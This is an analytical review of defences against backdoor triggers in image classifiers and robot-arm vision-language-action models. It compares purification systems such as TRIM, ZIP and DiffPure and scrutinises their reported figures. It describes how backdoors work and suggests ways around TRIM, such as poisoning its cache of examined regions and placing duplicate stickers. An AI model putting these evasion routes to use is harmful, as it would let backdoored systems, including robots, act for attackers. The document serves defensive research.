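Complex triggers were the hardest to defend against. With the input-aware triggers, 13.0% of attacks on CIFAR10 succeeded with the larger autoencoder and 10.5% with the smaller one. On German traffic signs the rates were 27.4% and 21.4%, worse than the 12.2% for Februus with Grad-CAM++. Against an invisible square of noise on the ten ImageNet classes, shrinking the picture slightly and padding it back to size left 4.8% of attacks successful, compared with 14.3% for BDMAE. Distortion alone can destroy a faint trigger, in which case locating the trigger first has no benefit.

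### Repainting the whole picture

If the generator is good enough, a defender could skip searching for the trigger and regenerate the entire picture. DiffPure does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures step by step. It adds a small amount of noise to the incoming picture, then runs the denoising steps to produce a clean-looking picture close to the original.

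The method was designed for adversarial perturbations, which are too faint for people to see. Visible triggers are harder to remove. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a perturbation that shifts neighbouring pixels up or down by 0.03 disappears in the noise. A solid 24×24 square that differs from its surroundings by 0.5 remains detectable, because the noise averaged over its 576 pixels has a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so the denoiser restores the square. Enough noise would hide the square, but it would also hide the digits on a speed-limit sign.

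Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure with a public diffusion model that works on 256×256-pixel images. Sampling was slow, so they used only 500 test images. On CIFAR10, 16.2% of attacks still succeeded with one sampling method and 15.6% with another, a difference well within chance for 500 images. With BDMAE, about 1% succeeded.

On faces, DiffPure's main problem was low clean accuracy. In the published examples, it changed people's expressions and features, which a face classifier relies on. It also failed to restore some digits on German signs and left the trigger in the picture. Results were worst on small pictures, which the method has to enlarge to 256 pixels and shrink again, and the regenerated versions often departed from the original content.

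ZIP, the system in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (2023), applies a simple transformation such as blurring to the whole image to destroy the trigger, then uses a pretrained diffusion model to restore what the transformation removed. SampDetox (2024) also works on the whole image, adding noise in two stages and then denoising it.

Repairing the whole image should work well against faint triggers that have no particular location, and some evidence supports this. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that ZIP cut the success rate of the blended attack on CIFAR10 from 100% to 3.62%, compared with 6.13% for the paper's own region-based system. But on the ten ImageNet classes, the same kind of attack still succeeded 88.12% of the time after ZIP, so the advantage is not reliable. The testers had an interest in a poor result for ZIP, and the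 blur strength may not have suited the larger images.

### TRIM: removing one region at a time

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's system, TRIM (Trigger Removal by Identifying Manipulated Regions), appeared as a preprint in September 2026. Like BDMAE, it needs only the classifier's labels. Instead of hiding random patches, it divides the picture into meaningful pieces and removes them one by one:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public network that outlines objects and parts of objects, divides the picture into regions. TRIM discards tiny regions and merges overlapping ones.
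2. TRIM sets aside every region that covers more than 25% of the picture, since it is probably the main object or the background.
3. It fills each remaining region from its surroundings, one region per copy of the picture, and runs the classifier on each copy. If the label changes, TRIM flags the region.
4. It combines all flagged regions into one mask, fills them together in the original picture, and classifies the result.

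In one published example, a yellow square makes the classifier label a cassette player as a tench, a kind of fish. Filling in the player's door, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and the base of a monitor doesn't change the label. When TRIM fills in the yellow square, the label changes to "cassette player".

TRIM uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, for large pictures. For CIFAR10 it uses a much older, non-generative method that fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of nearby known pixels. If such an average can repair a hole the size of a small sticker, Februus may not have needed to train a generator for some of its pictures.

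To save time, TRIM records the regions it has examined. A separate network turns each region into a list of numbers, and if a new region's numbers closely match an earlier region's, TRIM reuses the earlier result. After 1,000 pictures, only 10.23% of regions in CIFAR10 pictures and 27.66% in ImageNet pictures still needed a test fill.

An attacker could exploit this record with one extra picture, an attack that the published experiments do not test. Suppose the attacker's target label is "speed limit" and the first sticker TRIM processes is on a genuine speed-limit sign. Removing the sticker does not change the label, so TRIM records the sticker as harmless. When the same sticker later appears on a stop sign, TRIM matches it to the record and skips the test.

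Two copies of a sticker on one picture may also get past the test. If each copy is enough to activate the backdoor, removing either one alone does not change the label, so TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that several triggers can hide one another when TRIM removes them separately. In their test with two triggers in one picture, attack success still fell from 91.56% to 3.45%. But in the two-trigger examples they show, the triggers lead to different classes, so removing the dominant one does change the label. Februus handles two copies more easily because both appear in the same heatmap and it cuts them out together.

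### What TRIM achieved

All attacks in the main comparison used 3×3-pixel triggers and poisoned 10% of the training images. The figures are averages over five kinds of attack. ShrinkPad shrinks each image and pads it back to its original size, and FLARE detects poisoned samples.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR10 | Attack success, CIFAR10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-10 | Attack success, ImageNet-10 |
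|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.89% | 97.94% | 81.58% | 78.45% |
| ShrinkPad | 73.34% | 8.82% | 62.99% | 38.39% |
| ZIP | 80.19% | 35.23% | 61.49% | 42.61% |
| FLARE | 70.42% | 18.62% | 60.20% | 13.52% |
| TRIM | 85.83% | 3.77% | 76.81% | 5.06% |

TRIM was the best of the four on every average, but it was not compared with Februus or BDMAE. The ImageNet-10 used to test TRIM is also a different selection of ten classes from the one Sun and colleagues used, and the networks differ, so the two papers do not show which system is better.

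The dynamic attack, one of five tested on ImageNet-10, uses a trigger that varies from picture to picture. It succeeded on only 10.46% of pictures without any defence, which lowers the undefended average. TRIM cut the average success of the other four attacks from 95.45% to 4.85%. Its performance therefore hardly depends on the weak attack, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about dynamic triggers on large pictures.

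The method that achieved the 3.77% for CIFAR10 also raised the error rate on clean images from 8.1% to 14.2%. On German traffic signs, the loss of clean accuracy varied widely with the attack. It was 1.25 points for a classifier attacked with a *BadNets* patch, 7.0 points for a blended trigger, and 9.2 points for a physical-style patch. In the last case, the error rate quadrupled.

Some of the clean accuracies are hard to explain. In a test with 7×7-pixel triggers on CIFAR10, a classifier's accuracy on clean pictures was 82.31% without a defence and 87.20% with TRIM. Repairing a picture can occasionally correct a wrong answer, but here it would have had to do so for at least 4.89% of the pictures, and more if it caused any new errors. The paper does not discuss this.

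The main tables also omit accuracy on triggered images, so they do not show how often purification restores the true label. A chart plots accuracy after purification at different poisoning rates, but the text describes this accuracy only as stable.

Input-aware triggers were the hardest for TRIM as well. It lowered their attack success from 98.12% to 16.34%, but the remaining rate was more than twice that of any other attack on CIFAR10 in the paper. A pattern that differs in every picture rarely matches a recorded one, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy add that such patterns are harder to isolate region by region. TRIM did much better against a trigger whose parts were spread over the picture, lowering attack success to 2.03%, because removing one part was often enough to disable the trigger.

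### Why TRIM damages clean pictures

The test for triggers cannot tell a trigger from an important part of the object. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a clean photograph "dog", but the label changes to "cat" when TRIM fills in the muzzle, which covers 10% of the picture. TRIM flags the muzzle, fills it in and returns "cat". Because TRIM flags regions that change the label when filled in, any flag on a clean, correctly labeled picture causes an error, unless filling in several regions together happens to restore the label.

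The figures are consistent with this reasoning. For four attacks, the paper lists false-positive rates between 2.92% and 6.19%, presumably the share of clean pictures that TRIM flagged. The same classifiers lost between 1.9 and 5.6 percentage points of clean accuracy, and each loss was close to the corresponding false-positive rate.

Only the size limit and the record of earlier regions protect clean pictures, and both are sensitive to their settings. In a test on part of ImageNet-10 with a larger sticker, clean accuracy without a defence was 79.11%. With TRIM it depended on a setting for how many of the regions qualify for repair:

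| Setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 78.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.35 | 62.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.50 | 38.2% | 12.1% |

The required similarity between a new region and a recorded one mattered about as much. Clean accuracy was 73.1% when TRIM required a similarity of 0.95, 62.0% at the default of 0.9, and 24.9% at 0.8. With a lower threshold, TRIM presumably treats more harmless regions as triggers because they resemble a region it already judged to be one. A single setting can lower accuracy by 54 points, so the system is not robust in any ordinary sense, although Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe it as robust across a wide range of settings.

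The rule for calibrating the Februus threshold needs labelled clean images, which TRIM is meant to work without. A defender who has such images should use them to check TRIM's settings before relying on it.

SentiNet's test, which pastes the suspicious region onto other pictures, could reduce the false alarms, since a sticker would change the label of most of those pictures and a dog's muzzle would change hardly any. The test again requires clean pictures, which can be unlabelled, and many more predictions.

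### Artifacts and running time

TRIM measures visible damage separately from accuracy with an artifact ratio, the share of clean pictures on which the repair leaves a visible flaw. It flags pictures using SSIM and LPIPS (a similarity measure based on a neural network's features), and the flagged pictures are then inspected by hand.

The ratio grew with the size limit for regions. On CIFAR10 it was 2.77% with a limit of 20% of the picture, 3.18% with 30%, and 5.00% with no limit. On ImageNet-10 it was 1.00%, 1.60% and 4.50%, respectively. With the chosen limit of 25%, about 3% of CIFAR10 pictures and between 1% and 1.6% of ImageNet-10 pictures should therefore have flaws.

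Clean accuracy fell by about 6 and 5 points on the same two tasks, so visible flaws cannot account for most of the loss. Given the dog without its muzzle, Stable Diffusion might paint a convincing animal with no seam or blur, but the picture would still have lost the evidence for its label. A low artifact ratio therefore doesn't show that clean accuracy is preserved.

The largest practical drawback of diffusion is its running time. On an RTX 4090, a fast consumer graphics card, Stable Diffusion took 5.87 seconds per fill, about 200 times as long as Februus takes to process a face. SAM took another 0.53 seconds. In the test of the size limit, inpainting took about 7 seconds per ImageNet-10 picture. A car at 60 km/h travels almost 120 metres in that time.

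Even that figure is hard to reconcile with the method. The average picture had about 50 regions, and filling each one separately at 5.87 seconds would take about five minutes. With the record built up over 1,000 pictures, about 14 regions would still need filling, which would take well over a minute. The paper does not explain the difference. The fills may have run in batches, or the measurements may have used fewer denoising steps.

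Faster components reduce the running time considerably. A smaller version of SAM takes 0.022 seconds, and the classical fill takes 0.020 seconds. With 50 regions, the fills and the classifier's predictions would then take about 3 seconds if run one after another, and less in batches. That may be acceptable for photographs uploaded to a website, but it is still far too slow for a moving car. The paper calls the system "deployment-tunable" instead of real-time.

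### Rebuilding patches for robots

Researchers have also applied the same approach to robots, where a trigger changes an action instead of a label. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take a camera image and an instruction and return the movements of a robot arm. In the main tests, a checkerboard that covered 10% of the view made the robot perform a dangerous movement, such as striking a table.

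The Bera defence cuts out suspicious patches and rebuilds them with a masked autoencoder. It flags patches whose representations inside the model are unusual compared with those of clean recordings and that also attract strong attention in the model's later layers. The defender therefore needs access to the model's internals and a set of clean recordings, neither of which BDMAE requires, and also has to fine-tune the autoencoder for the task.

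Li and colleagues report that attack success on four tasks with OpenVLA, a public model of this kind, fell from between 90% and 97% to at most 6.67%, while performance on clean trials fell by at most 3.33 points. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so one trial changes it by 3.33 points, and small differences between methods mean little.

They also compared rebuilding the suspicious patches with leaving them blank, a comparison that is missing for Februus. Their summary score averages clean performance with the share of attacks that fail. The full system scored 87.51 on average, but only 68.33 when it set the suspicious patches to zero without rebuilding them, so rebuilding added about 19 points. Choosing the patches without the search for unusual representations reduced the score further, to 57.50, so finding the right patches mattered even more than filling them. However, they did not try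 leaving the patches out altogether, which disrupts this type of network less than zeroing them.

Two of the baselines, ZIP and SampDetox, did badly. When OpenVLA had to grasp a drink can, the attack succeeded in 96.67% of trials without a defence, 93.33% with SampDetox and 76.67% with ZIP. Blur or noise mild enough to leave the can recognisable also leaves most of a large checkerboard intact.

Stopping the attack did not always restore the intended action. With another model, DexGraspVLA, Bera reduced attack success to an average of 8.33% over the four tasks, but the robot completed the intended action in only 74.17% of the triggered trials. If both figures describe the same trials, then in about one trial out of six the robot performed neither the attacker's action nor the intended one.
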